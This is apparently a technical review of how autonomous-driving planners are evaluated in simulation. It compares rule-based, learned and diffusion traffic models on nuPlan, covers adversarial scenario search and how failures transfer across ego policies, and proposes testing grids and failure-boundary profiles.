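The planners ranked in nearly the same order with SMART traffic as with IDM traffic, with a rank correlation of 0.99 on Val14 and 0.98 on Test14-hard. On Val14, CaRL tied with PDM-Closed with IDM and moved one point ahead with SMART. On Test14-hard, it had a large lead with both. The results on these two sets are good evidence that planners score lower with SMART than with IDM, but they give little evidence that testing with IDM puts the wrong planner first.

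### Lower scores without more crashes

A planner's nuPlan score can fall without an increase in collisions. Hagedorn and colleagues split the Val14 scores into their components and found that progress fell for eleven of the thirteen planners. The at-fault collision component got worse for all six imitation planners but improved for five of the other seven, including CaRL. CaRL's collision component improved slightly, but it lost 3 points overall because it made less progress and more often came within a short time of hitting something.

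Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, found a similar pattern with SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed that can change lanes. nuPlan gives a planner zero for a scenario if it covers less than a fifth of the distance the human covered. On Test14-hard, this happened to SPDM in 5% of scenarios with IDM traffic and 12% with SMART traffic. The collision component of its score barely changed, from 97.2 to 97.8 out of 100. So SMART traffic made SPDM get stuck more often without making it crash more. These scores don't show whether the planner is at fault, because a SMART car that stops in the road for no good reason would have the same effect.

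The biggest losses on Val14 came in scenes that look easy. All thirteen planners scored lower when stopping behind another car, by 10 points on average, and twelve scored lower when waiting in traffic. PlanTF lost 35 points in scenes where it only had to follow the car ahead. In these scenes the ego's progress depends on the car ahead, and a car controlled by SMART may pull away late or stop early.

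In lane changes, by contrast, ten of the thirteen planners scored higher with SMART traffic than with IDM traffic. A SMART car can open a gap while the ego is still moving over, whereas an IDM car does not react until the ego is in front of it. The IDM planner gained most, 9 points in lane changes and 12 in passing through pick-up and drop-off areas. When IDM drives both the ego and the traffic, neither car reacts to the other until they share a lane, and then both brake hard or collide.

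The same limitation matters at junctions, where paths cross. Peng and colleagues show an IDM car that follows the centre line of its lane through a turn and cuts across the ego's path, while a car driven by their model adjusts its turn to leave room. The benefit to planners varied with the direction of the turn, though. In Hagedorn and colleagues' test, eight planners scored higher with SMART traffic when starting a right turn, but only four did when starting a left turn.

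### Lane changes in dense traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues also used 30 lane-change scenarios from interPlan, a set of nuPlan scenes that its makers altered by hand to make them harder. Ten have light traffic, ten medium and ten dense. These are the average scores of six planners, with IDM traffic before the arrow and SMART traffic after it:

| Planner | Light | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
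| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| DTPP | 65 → 58 | 66 → 56 | 73 → 24 |
| GC-PGP | 27 → 35 | 17 → 10 | 61 → 0 |
| PlanTF | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |

Here the traffic changes the order of the planners. In dense traffic, the rank correlation between scores in IDM traffic and scores in SMART traffic is only about 0.4 across all thirteen planners. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that learned planners fail abruptly once they reach their limits, whereas rule-based planners decline gradually, for example by giving up on the lane change. They suggest that CaRL did worse because it was trained in IDM traffic.

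With ten scenarios, one scenario can change the average by up to 10 points. CaRL's 37-point drop could come from four scenarios, and in light and medium traffic CaRL scored higher with SMART than with IDM. GC-PGP's drop is harder to explain by chance. To average 61, it must have scored above zero in at least seven scenarios, but with SMART it scored zero in all ten. However, SMART always took its most probable movement, so GC-PGP may never have encountered a driver who would have left the gap open.

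Surprisingly, eight of the thirteen planners scored higher in dense IDM traffic than in light IDM traffic, including GC-PGP, which went from 27 to 61. A planner that finds no gap in dense traffic may stay in its lane and score points for driving safely, whereas in light traffic it attempts the manoeuvre and fails. If so, the fall from 61 to 0 is so large partly because 61 was a generous score. Not all the learned planners failed abruptly, either. With SMART, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner scored higher in dense traffic than in light traffic, while DTPP, a hybrid, dropped from 58 to 24.

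### A planner that counts on other drivers to respond

*Driving is a Game* introduces BIBeR, a planner for which the choice of traffic should matter more than usual. BIBeR takes 128 candidate trajectories from SPDM and predicts five possible futures for each nearby vehicle. In each of ten rounds, it goes through the drivers, starting with the ego, and puts more weight on the options that work well for each one given what the others currently seem likely to do. BIBeR can therefore predict that a car behind will brake if the ego merges, and so take a gap that a more cautious planner would refuse. It also tracks how well its adjusted predictions match each vehicle's actual movements, and relies on them less when they have been wrong.

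This reasoning needs traffic that behaves as the predictor expects. The predictor learned from human driving, and Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues found that it could not reliably predict IDM cars. For tests with IDM and replay they therefore made a second version, BIBeR-CV, which first filters the candidate trajectories by assuming that other cars hold their speed. They tested both versions with SMART too:

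| Planner | Test14-hard, replay | Test14-hard, IDM | Test14-hard, SMART | Lane changes, IDM | Lane changes, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPDM | – | 80.8 | 75.0 | 84.1 | 63.4 |
| BIBeR | 73.0 | 79.6 | 75.7 | 81.2 | 70.0 |
| BIBeR-CV | 80.3 | 83.0 | 76.3 | 84.5 | 66.0 |

In the 30 interPlan lane changes, BIBeR came last of the three with IDM traffic and first with SMART traffic. A developer who tested only with IDM would have dropped the version that did best in SMART's responsive traffic. On Test14-hard, BIBeR trailed BIBeR-CV by 7.3 points with replay, 3.4 with IDM and half a point with SMART.

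The lane-change result is based on few scenarios. Most of BIBeR's lead over SPDM comes from the time-to-collision metric, which BIBeR passed in 26 scenarios and SPDM in 20. BIBeR's predictor and the SMART traffic also both learned from nuPlan recordings, so BIBeR may do well because it can predict this particular traffic, which doesn't mean it would predict people equally well. With SMART traffic on Val14, where interactions are simpler, BIBeR scored below both SPDM and BIBeR-CV.

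The paper shares an author with Hagedorn and colleagues' paper, and most of its SMART scores for older planners match theirs to within rounding, so these scores are not an independent check on their results.

### Diffusion traffic moves the scores the other way

The results conflict most clearly for Diffusion Planner, an ego policy from Zheng, Liang and colleagues' *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025). It and Peng and colleagues' traffic model both use diffusion, but they are separate systems. On Test14-hard, Peng and colleagues saw the planner's score rise from 68.83 with IDM traffic to 75.70 with diffusion traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues saw it fall from 68 with IDM to 63 with SMART. The two IDM scores are nearly equal, so both teams evidently ran much the same planner on the same scenes.

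The next table lists all of Peng and colleagues' planners and includes their scores in replayed traffic. The replay scores come from *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), except Diffusion Planner's, which come from Zheng and colleagues for Test14-random and from *Driving is a Game* for Test14-hard. Test14-random uses randomly chosen scenes from the same 14 scenario types as Test14-hard. The SMART column repeats Hagedorn and colleagues' results.

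| Planner | Random, replay | Random, diffusion | Random, IDM | Hard, replay | Hard, diffusion | Hard, IDM | Hard, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human drive | 94 | 94 | 76 | 86 | 86 | 69 | 64 |
| IDM planner | 70 | 71 | 72 | 56 | 57 | 62 | 55 |
| PDM-Closed | 90 | 91 | 92 | 65 | 67 | 75 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 90 | 90 | 91 | 66 | 67 | 76 | 72 |
| GC-PGP | 56 | 60 | 56 | 43 | 46 | 43 | 41 |
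| UrbanDriver | 63 | 66 | 61 | 52 | 56 | 49 | 38 |
| RasterModel | 70 | 66 | 69 | 49 | 51 | 52 | – |
| PlanTF | 86 | 85 | 79 | 73 | 73 | 60 | 58 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89 | 88 | 83 | 76 | 76 | 69 | 63 |

Replacing IDM traffic with diffusion traffic lowered the scores of the rule-based planners and PDM-Hybrid, and raised those of every learned planner except RasterModel. On Test14-hard, PDM-Closed beat PlanTF and Diffusion Planner when IDM or SMART controlled the traffic, but lost to both with diffusion traffic. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that tests with IDM had not shown the learned planners' skill at interacting with others.

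On Test14-hard with diffusion traffic, PlanTF had a higher overall score than PDM-Closed but avoided serious failures about as often. PDM-Closed scored above zero, which means that it avoided a serious failure, in 80.9% of scenarios, and PlanTF did so in 79.4%. PlanTF's lead comes from driving better when there was no serious failure. It did reasonably well on every main component of the score in 67% of all scenarios, compared with 47% for PDM-Closed.

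### Why the two traffic models might disagree

Judging by the table, Peng and colleagues' diffusion traffic may behave much like replay, an explanation neither team tested. On Test14-hard, planner scores with this traffic differ from the replay scores by 1.7 points on average and from the IDM scores by 7.7. The replayed human drive cannot react to other cars, so its score should fall when they do something new. It scores 85.96 with replayed traffic and 85.85 with diffusion traffic, but 69 with IDM and 64 with SMART.

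Scores for the same planner vary between papers, so small gaps in the table mean little. On Test14-hard with replay, Zheng and colleagues report 69.7 for PlanTF, while Cheng and colleagues report 72.7. The two papers' scores for UrbanDriver on Test14-random differ by 11 points. Differences of that size would not remove the overall pattern.

Two features of the diffusion traffic could explain this result. All but a few of the vehicles replay the recording, and the model treats each reactive car's goal as nearly certain, like its past movements. If those goals come from the recording, a car may adjust its speed or path for the ego but still head for the place where the recorded car ended up. SMART cars have no such goal. Hagedorn and colleagues saw them make U-turns, change lanes and stop at the roadside, and over 15 seconds such choices can turn a recorded scene into a different one.

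Replay-like traffic would also favour the planners that gained. Imitation planners learn from recordings in which every other car does what it really did. *DriveMLP* (2026) hypothesises that such planners come to depend on links between the other cars' positions and the correct action, and that these links break once the cars start to react. This fits the Val14 scores reported by Zheng and colleagues, in which PlanTF drops from 84 with replay to 77 with IDM, and Diffusion Planner from 90 to 83, while PDM-Closed stays at about 92. Switching from IDM to diffusion traffic may simply restore the points that imitation planners lost between replay and IDM.

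Cheng and colleagues chose PDM-Closed's worst scenes for Test14-hard, which could explain part of that planner's drop. If they chose them using replayed traffic, the set contains scenes where PDM-Closed happened to do badly under replay, and any traffic close to replay will tend to reproduce those failures. Test14-random has no such selection, and PDM-Closed lost only one point there when diffusion traffic replaced IDM, compared with eight on Test14-hard.

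When the ego drives exactly as the human did, a good traffic model should keep the other cars close to what real drivers did. The replayed human's high score with diffusion traffic is therefore not in itself a defect, and SMART's low scores may partly reflect SMART's own mistakes. But it is suspicious that planners which depart from the recording, such as PDM-Closed, also score almost the same with diffusion traffic as with replay.

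### What follows from the disagreement

Testers can't correct IDM scores by subtracting a fixed bias. Hagedorn and colleagues found that IDM overestimates planners' performance relative to SMART, while Peng and colleagues found that it underestimates learned planners' performance relative to their diffusion traffic. Two traffic models can both resemble recorded driving more closely than IDM does and still produce opposite rankings of PDM-Closed and PlanTF. Neither team had scores from real traffic to compare with, so neither result shows how these planners would perform among human drivers.

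The effect of traffic on planner scores is hard to isolate, partly because replacing one traffic model with another changes many things at once. *AETHER* tested four planners with replayed traffic and then with reactive traffic that drove the same vehicles from the same starting states along the same routes. Over 656 pairs of episodes, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, a difference small enough to be chance, and the ranking of the planners stayed the same. With a few IDM vehicles instead, about half of the episodes changed outcome and the scores went up. *AETHER* acknowledges that this comparison cannot isolate the effect of IDM, because the number of cars changed as well as their behaviour.

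*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) makes a narrower change to the traffic on Test14-hard. The same learned model drives the traffic in both conditions, normally in the first and with up to two vehicles at a time acting as adversaries in the second. A similar experiment could test the explanation for Peng and colleagues' scores by varying the number of vehicles that use the diffusion model from none to all, and repeating the runs without the goals. If the scores stay near the replay scores until most of the cars react, realistic interaction explains little of the rise over IDM.

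Testing the traffic models directly would also help. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) does this in nuPlan by pairing a traffic model with an ego that drives reasonably but differently from the recording, and measuring whether the surrounding vehicles respond. Running SMART and the diffusion traffic through the same set of such drives would be a better way to choose between them than comparing the planners' scores.

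## Choosing the ego policies used to search for failures

Ordinary traffic seldom causes a crash, whichever model controls it, so a planner may complete thousands of episodes without encountering a situation that would make it fail. Developers therefore also use adversarial search, in which an algorithm alters the surrounding traffic until a given ego fails. The tester has to choose the ego, and that choice can change which failures the search finds.

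### How an adversarial search works

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, write the search as an optimisation problem:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(x)}\bigl[g(F(x))\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is a scenario, $p_\theta$ is the distribution that scenarios are drawn from, $F$ is the driving system and $g$ measures risk, for instance as the collision rate. The algorithm runs $F$ on a batch of scenarios, scores how badly it did and adjusts $\theta$ to make the next batch worse for $F$. Because the score depends on $F$, the resulting scenarios fit its particular weaknesses. A search against an ego that reacts late to cars from the left will mostly produce cars from the left. Another ego might handle all of those scenarios and still be equally weak against cars from the right.

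If only collisions counted, the easiest solution would be a car that swerves across the road and rams the ego. Search methods therefore penalise unrealistic motion. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RiskFlow*, steer a few cars towards their neighbours but add a penalty when any part of a car leaves the road. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, start from a diffusion model of recorded traffic and penalise every departure from what it would normally generate. Leaving out an optional term, their search minimises

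$$J = \mathbb{E}[\Phi] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_u \,\|\, p_0)$$

$\Phi$ is low when the scene ends in a failure or close to one. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the altered traffic $p_u$ differs from the model's normal traffic $p_0$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

The search begins by running the scene normally with the chosen ego. The algorithm uses the times to collision in that run to pick the few vehicles that are most often in a tight group. A small language model rejects those that could not plausibly interfere, such as parked cars that block nothing. The diffusion model then generates new motion for the traffic, with an extra term that pushes the selected cars towards a collision. Where the layout allows, these cars form a chain in which a distant car disturbs a nearer one and only the last confronts the ego. The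 ego affects the result both by influencing which cars are selected and by reacting to them.

The failure rate depends heavily on how hard the algorithm pushes traffic to make the ego fail. When Guo and colleagues applied only the terms that keep traffic physically possible and within the rules, the ego failed in 3.57% of runs. With only the adversarial push, it failed in 87.86%, but a car left the road in more of the runs and the motion matched real driving less well. With both, the ego failed in 51.43%. These rates are not estimates of how often the planner would crash in normal use.

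### One adversary against three egos

Guo and colleagues also ran their search, at one fixed strength, against three egos in scenes from nuScenes, a set of recorded urban drives. One ego follows the lane graph by hand-written rules, another uses the IDM formula, and the third, BITS, is partly learned. In brackets are the numbers of runs that the percentages imply:

| Ego | Failed | Front impact | Side impact | Rear impact | Relative speed at impact |
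|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-graph planner | 51.43% (18) | 11.43% (4) | 42.86% (15) | 28.57% (10) | 2.11 m/s |
| IDM planner | 51.43% (18) | 25.71% (9) | 24.71% (–) | 25.71% (9) | 2.23 m/s |
| BITS | 25.71% (9) | 17.14% (6) | 20.00% (7) | 17.14% (6) | 19.70 m/s |

All but one of the percentages are multiples of 1/35. Since the figures are averages over seven random seeds, each ego probably drove only five scenes, once per seed. The exception, 24.71%, may be a misprint for 25.71%, which would be nine of the 35 runs and fit the paper's description of IDM's impacts as evenly spread.

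The lane-graph planner and the IDM planner have the same failure rate, but the lane-graph planner had side impacts in 15 runs and IDM in about nine. Guo and colleagues think that the adversary exploits the lane-graph planner's rigid lane-keeping by cutting in, and overwhelms IDM with both sudden braking and merging. That is plausible, since IDM ignores cars beside it until they enter its lane, but this might also lead one to expect more side impacts with IDM. The difference is about six runs from five scenes, so it could easily be due to chance.

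Equal failure rates also don't show whether the two planners failed in the same places. With 18 failures each in 35 runs, they may have failed in exactly the same scenes and seeds or have had only one failure in common. If all the failures match, the planners probably share a weakness or the scenes are too hard. If only one does, a developer could learn a lot from whichever planner passed a scene that the other failed. A list of outcomes for each scene would distinguish the two cases.

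BITS failed half as often as the other planners, but at about nine times the speed. A collision at 19.7 m/s (71 km/h) could be fatal, whereas one at 2 m/s is comparable to a bump while parking. If the square of the speed is a rough measure of crash energy, BITS's crash energy per run is about forty times that of either other planner. Guo and colleagues conclude that BITS copes with slow interactions but is brittle in fast ones.

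However, the speed of BITS's crashes may have as much to do with the attacking cars as with BITS. When rival search methods produced impacts above 17 m/s, Guo and colleagues took the high speeds as a sign of unrealistic traffic, because cars in those tests also left the road more often. They do not give realism or off-road figures for the BITS runs. In another of their tests, choosing the attacking cars at random instead of by their usual method raised the average impact speed from 2.58 to 18.25 m/s.

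The impact types are also hard to interpret because their counts add up to more than the number of failed runs. The lane-graph planner has 29 across all types but only 18 failed runs, and BITS has 19 but only nine. A single run can include several impacts if the simulation continues after the first, but BITS would then have to average more than two different types per failed run. The impact columns may include contacts that the failure rate leaves out. Until that is clear, the table is better evidence that planners can fail in different ways than of how each one fails.

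The search also generated a separate attack for each ego. It never tested BITS on the scenes that made the lane-graph planner fail, so the experiment doesn't show whether BITS would have failed in them too.

### Fixed test sets can carry the same bias

A hard test set has a similar problem if its makers used one planner to choose the scenes. Suppose two equally good planners, A and B, each fail in 100 of 1,000 scenes, with 30 failures in common. On a "hard" set made from A's failures, A fails every time and B fails 30% of the time. The result is reversed on a set made from B's failures.

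Test14-hard, which selects the scenes where PDM-Closed scored lowest, is a milder case because a low score need not mean a failure. The selection still seems to put PDM-Closed at a disadvantage when traffic is replayed. PDM-Closed scores 25 points lower on Test14-hard than on Test14-random, and PDM-Hybrid, which builds on the same rules, scores 24 points lower. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner each lose only 13 points, and the IDM planner loses 14. But RasterModel, which is unrelated to PDM-Closed, loses 21 points, so a large drop doesn't prove that selection caused it.

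The pattern disappears with IDM traffic, where PDM-Closed loses 17 points and PlanTF loses 19. This is consistent with the makers having picked the scenes using replay, which would make the set hard for one planner paired with one traffic policy. The set also lacks scenes that PDM-Closed handles well and other planners don't, and rerunning it won't add them.

### Do failures transfer to other egos?

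A failure transfers if a scene found with one ego also makes another fail. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) reported an early test of this with four systems that plan from lidar data. IL imitates human driving directly, while NMP, PLT and P3 also detect other road users and predict their movements. For each of 409 recorded scenes, the search tried 75 variations of one nearby vehicle's path to find the worst. That vehicle had to stay on the road, keep within set limits on acceleration and turning, and avoid both the other vehicles and the path the ego's human driver had taken.

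The next table gives the percentage of scenes in which each system's plan led to a collision within five seconds. The first row is for the unaltered scenes.

| Scenes found with | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 20.4 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| IL | 25.2 | 17.1 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| NMP | 24.9 | 42.2 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| PLT | 21.2 | 21.5 | 31.6 | 13.1 |
| P3 | 26.4 | 24.2 | 22.2 | 32.0 |

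Most of the increase in collisions did not transfer to other policies. The search against NMP raised NMP's collision rate by 27.7 points, but raised the others' by only 2.4 to 5.5. Judging transfer requires the baseline rates in the first row. IL collided in 21.2% of the scenes found with PLT, for example, but its baseline rate is 20.4%. PLT and P3 collided slightly less than usual in scenes found with IL.

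The choice of search ego can reverse the safety ranking. P3 is the safest of the four systems on scenes found with IL but the worst on scenes found with P3. Scenes found with P3 transferred best, raising the other systems' collision rates by 6 to 10 points. Wang and colleagues connect this with P3's greater robustness. P3 had the fewest collisions to begin with, so the search may have needed situations that are difficult for more general reasons. IL, at the other extreme, already crashed in a fifth of the scenes, and the search against it found little that was new.

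Retraining also shows how closely the scenes fit the system used to find them. After P3 was trained further on scenes found with it, its collision rate on such scenes fell from 32.0% to 17.7%, a drop of 45%. On scenes found with the other systems, its collision rate fell by only 17% to 22%. Even the 45% overstates the improvement, because the test scenes fit the old version's weaknesses. Checking whether P3 had become harder to defeat would require a new search with the retrained version as the ego.

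All of these tests were open-loop. Each system received one second of lidar data and made a single five-second plan that it could not correct, while the altered car followed a fixed path. Fixed paths can make transfer look lower than it should. Suppose a crossing point is 40 m ahead of the ego, and the attacker reaches it after four seconds. An ego driving at 10 m/s arrives at the same time, and they collide. An ego driving at 8 m/s is still 8 m short, so the attacker passes in front of it. The slower ego avoids the crash without reacting, but an attack one second later might have hit it.

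Later work reports more transfer of failures between models. In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) left the driving models out of the search, because rendering camera images for every candidate would have taken too much computation. Their algorithm instead rewards a car for getting close to the ego without hitting it or leaving the road. In the 156 resulting scenes, UniAD, an end-to-end model, had an average collision rate of 3.95%, compared with 0.29% on the original recordings. They then took the scenes in which one model failed and tested three others on them. The other models also failed in a substantial share of these scenes.

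Scenes not shaped by any particular model should transfer better than AdvSim's. But Xu and colleagues counted a model as failing a scene if it planned a collision at any of the roughly 39 moments tested. If UniAD's collisions were scattered at random, its rate of 3.95% per moment would already mean at least one failure in about four-fifths of the scenes. Real failures cluster, so the true share will be lower, but the filtered scenes show transfer only to the extent that each model fails on them more often than it does across all 156 scenes.

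The highest rates come from Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, who worked in closed loop in CARLA. They trained a policy to control the attacking vehicle against one ego, called SAC after its learning algorithm. For each route they kept the ten most dangerous of 3,000 episodes and replayed them with SAC and with two other egos, PPO and TD3. SAC crashed in 94.6% of them, PPO in 88.5% and TD3 in 85.0%. (This PPO shares only its learning algorithm with the self-play policy of the same name.)

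However, all three egos receive only the same four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, their speed, their rate of turning, and whether there is a vehicle in front. So none of them can detect a car coming from the side. If an attack from the side defeats all three, that may reflect their inputs more than anything the search discovered.

In a second test, which included more capable egos, Ruan and colleagues generated 100 left turns across oncoming traffic, this time with CARLA's built-in Autopilot as the ego. Autopilot itself crashed in 11% of them. Two neural planners that see far more of the scene, AIM-BEV and TransFuser, crashed in 15% and 16%. TD3 crashed in 57%, SAC in 79% and PPO in 88%. PPO probably drives badly at such junctions, and its 88% is hard to call transfer when Autopilot, for which the scenes were made, rarely crashed. Scenes from KING, an older search method, gave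 similar results, with crash rates of 9% for Autopilot and 96% for PPO.

### Crashes that no planner could avoid

Some failures transfer to every ego policy because no planner could have prevented them. If a car pulls out and stops 5 m ahead of an ego travelling at 15 m/s, and there is no room to steer around it, the ego would have to brake at 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 m/s² to avoid a crash. That is more than twice what tyres can manage on a dry road, so every ego crashes. A search that rewards collisions will increasingly produce scenes like this unless something prevents it. Its transfer rate will be high, but these scenes will be useless for choosing between planners or improving them.

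A realism penalty is not enough to rule out unavoidable crashes, because real drivers sometimes cause them. AdvSim and *Challenger* also discard any scene in which the ego would collide by following the human driver's recorded path, so at least one safe path always remains. This rule favours planners that imitate people, since a planner that copied the recorded drive exactly would pass every scene. It also removes scenes in which the ego should brake or swerve away from the recorded path, and those are among the most useful for testing a planner's reactions.

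*ScenePilot* instead uses physics to judge whether a collision is avoidable. At every step it calculates how much room the two vehicles would need if both braked as hard as possible without delay, and how far they could move sideways before contact. It combines these into a score that is negative when neither braking nor steering could prevent a collision. When the score gets too low, the training stops rewarding danger and rewards a return to avoidable situations. The calculation limits the ego's braking to 3 m/s², so stopping from 10 m/s takes 16.7 m, compared with about 6 m at 8 m/s². A real car should therefore be easily able to avoid a crash that the method counts as avoidable. The method makes unavoidable moments rare but doesn't eliminate them.

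Ruan and colleagues varied how far from the limit the traffic had to stay. In training, the ego crashed in 37.6% of episodes when the required margin was between 0 and 0.1 on their scale, in 10.7% when it was between 0.2 and 0.3, and never at 0.35. Close to the limit, only an almost perfect response avoids the crash, so egos with different small flaws will all fail. Further away, an ego fails only if it has a more specific weakness. Transfer would therefore probably fall as the margin grows, and the remaining failures would be more informative about each planner. Measuring transfer rates at each margin would test this.

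Keeping only the worst few episodes can lower transfer by favouring flukes that depend on one ego's exact timing, or raise it by favouring attacks so severe that no ego policy can avoid them. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge the first risk, noting that their selection may favour the kinds of failure to which SAC is prone. Reporting transfer for a random sample of all the failures found, as well as for the worst ones, would show how much the selection matters.

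### Varying one parameter until the behaviour changes

A search finds individual failures but doesn't show how close each planner was to passing. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) instead change one measured feature of a scene in steps and record where each planner's behaviour changes. They call the result a failure-boundary profile. They set the steps in advance, so one planner's failures don't affect which scenes the others are tested on.

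In one set of scenes, two parked cars stand on either side of the road, and the gap between them shrinks over 12 steps from 3.64 m to nothing. The ego is 1.84 m wide, and the rules of the test count a gap below 2.30 m as blocked. For each width $x$, Bulat and colleagues estimate two probabilities: that the planner tries to go through, which they call commitment, and that it gets through without contact, which they call competence. They fit a curve to each,

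$$\hat P(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta (x-x^*)}}$$

and report $x^*$, the width at which the probability is one half. If a planner's commitment boundary is at a narrower gap than its competence boundary, there is a range of widths in which it goes ahead and hits something.

TFv6 and BridgeDrive behave differently when a gap is too narrow, although their average CARLA driving scores in these scenes are similar (64.3 and 62.7). Their competence boundaries, the gap widths below which they stop succeeding, are also close (2.84 m and 2.90 m). TFv6 stops attempting gaps at 2.82 m, almost exactly at its competence boundary, and it stopped in all 12 runs with a blocked gap. BridgeDrive attempts every width, even when the cars are touching, and in one case it pushed a parked car 55 m. The driving score doesn't separate the two planners well because it rewards progress along the route, so a planner that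 forces its way through may gain enough points to offset the collision penalty.

The same method works with moving traffic. In two sets of scenes, the ego must turn left across oncoming traffic, and the time between cars varies. In 29 runs per planner, the gap was too short and the ego should have waited. A rule-based expert that receives exact object positions waited in 13 of these runs, TFv6 in six and BridgeDrive in three. The other learned planners never waited, even though two of them nearly always stopped for a blocked gap between parked cars.

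A planner's boundary can differ even between similar scenes. SimLingo needed the widest gap of any planner to pass between the parked cars, 3.38 m, but in another set of scenes it got through the narrowest, 2.44 m between a vending machine and street barriers. HiP-AD's results were nearly the reverse. Testers therefore need several kinds of scene, because a boundary describes how a planner handles only one kind.

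Relying on a single planner to decide which scenes are possible can be misleading. In scenes where a vending machine juts into the lane, there was always at least 2.32 m of free road, and HiP-AD got through cleanly 20 times, but the expert hit the machine in all 36 runs. Anyone using only the expert as a check would have wrongly concluded that the way was blocked.

Profiles also have limits. A person has to think of the parameter to vary, so profiles will not reveal surprising combinations of movements that a search might find. With three runs per step, many boundaries are imprecise. TFv6's boundary in one oncoming-traffic test could lie anywhere from about 1.5 to 6.6 seconds. The labels "blocked" and "too short" also depend on safety margins chosen by Bulat and colleagues. When they varied those margins, the best and worst planners stayed the same, but the order in the middle changed.

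### Searching with several egos

A tester who wants to compare planners should run the search with several egos, giving each the same number of attempts and the same realism penalty. The egos should differ in how they work and what they can detect. They could include a rule-based planner, one that imitates people and one that learned by trial and error. At least one should be strong, because weak egos tend to fail for reasons that have little to do with the attack, and AdvSim's most transferable scenes came from its most robust system. Strong egos yield fewer failures per attempt, as Autopilot's 11% suggests, so the search must allow enough attempts to find them.

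Each failure then needs two checks before it counts. The first is to repeat the run, because results can vary even when the settings don't. Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scene twice with identical settings and got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The second is to show that the crash was avoidable. The best proof is a drive that avoids it, by another ego, the recorded human or a scripted manoeuvre. If none of these succeeds, a physics calculation like *ScenePilot*'s may still show that the ego had room to avoid the crash. Failures that don't pass the second check belong in a separate list, since a planner might still have avoided them by slowing down earlier.

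Next, every ego drives every scenario the searches found, including those from its own search, as well as the original scene without the attack. If the attackers follow fixed paths, it helps to repeat the runs with the attack shifted about a second earlier and later, so that an ego doesn't pass merely by arriving late. For the most important scenarios, the tester can also vary one parameter, such as the gap at which a car cuts in, to find where each ego starts to fail. Knowing that planner A needs a 9 m gap and planner B needs 6 m is more useful to a developer than knowing that A crashed and B did not.

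The results should be reported in a table like AdvSim's, with a row for each ego used in the search, a column for each ego tested and a row for the unaltered scenes. The table should also give the number of scenes in each row, because a rate based on eleven scenes is less reliable than one based on 300. It should include the types and speeds of the collisions, which Guo and colleagues found can differ greatly between egos. The rates apply only to deliberately hostile traffic. Comparing the planners in ordinary traffic requires a grid of ego and traffic policy pairings.

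One can compare two planners fairly from such a table by using only the scenes found with other egos. PLT and P3 have high collision rates, 31.6% and 32.0%, each on the scenes found with that planner as the ego. On the scenes found with IL, PLT collided in 9.5% and P3 in 6.8%. On those found with NMP, PLT collided in 14.5% and P3 in 14.0%. P3 did slightly better on both sets, as it did on the unaltered scenes.

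## Testing every planner with every traffic policy

To compare planners in traffic that isn't designed to hit them, a tester can run every ego policy with every traffic policy on the same scenarios. The results form a grid, with one cell for each pairing. BehaviorBench has five planners, eight traffic policies and two sets of 1,000 scenarios, which makes 80 cells and 80,000 episodes before any repeats. Distelzweig and colleagues timed a simple planner on one processor core at 1.84 seconds per scenario in BehaviorBench, compared with 27.25 seconds in nuPlan. At those speeds, 80,000 episodes take less than two days in BehaviorBench and about 25 days in nuPlan.

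The eight traffic policies are log replay, IDM, SMART, self-play PPO, and one reward-conditioned network in four settings (aggressive, normal, cautious and a mixture of the three). IDM, SMART and PPO also serve as planners. The fourth planner is PDM, the same rule-based design as PDM-Closed, which here chooses among 15 candidate trajectories and assumes that every other car will keep its current velocity for four seconds. The fifth is PDM+PPO, a hybrid by Distelzweig and colleagues. It follows PDM until all 15 candidates score zero, then simulates PPO's eight most probable actions for one second each and picks the best.

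### Choosing the interactive scenarios

Both sets of scenarios come from the validation part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Random1k is a plain random sample. For Interactive1k, Distelzweig and colleagues gave each scene an interactivity score and kept the 1,000 highest:

$$S_{\text{int}} = \lambda \sum_i w_i \,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i}{\tau_i},\,1\right)$$

Each $c_i$ is a measurement of the scene, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\tau_i$ is the value at which it earns full marks:

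| Measurement | Weight | Full marks at |
|---|---|---|
| Road users whose recorded paths cross the ego's | 0.30 | 4 |
| Time steps with less than 3 s to a collision | 0.20 | 60 |
| Changes in the ego's acceleration, weighted by closeness to others | 0.15 | 60 |
| Changes in the ego's steering, weighted the same way | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Road users within 40 m at the start | 0.10 | 10 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.10 | 100 m |

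The multiplier $\lambda$ is 1 if reaching the goal takes a turn or a lane change, and 0.5 otherwise. For example, three cars might cross the ego's path during a left turn, with 30 critical time steps, ten road users nearby and the goal 60 m away. If the acceleration and steering terms each reach half their threshold, the scene scores 0.225 + 0.10 + 0.075 + 0.075 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.635. The same values on a straight road would give 0.318.

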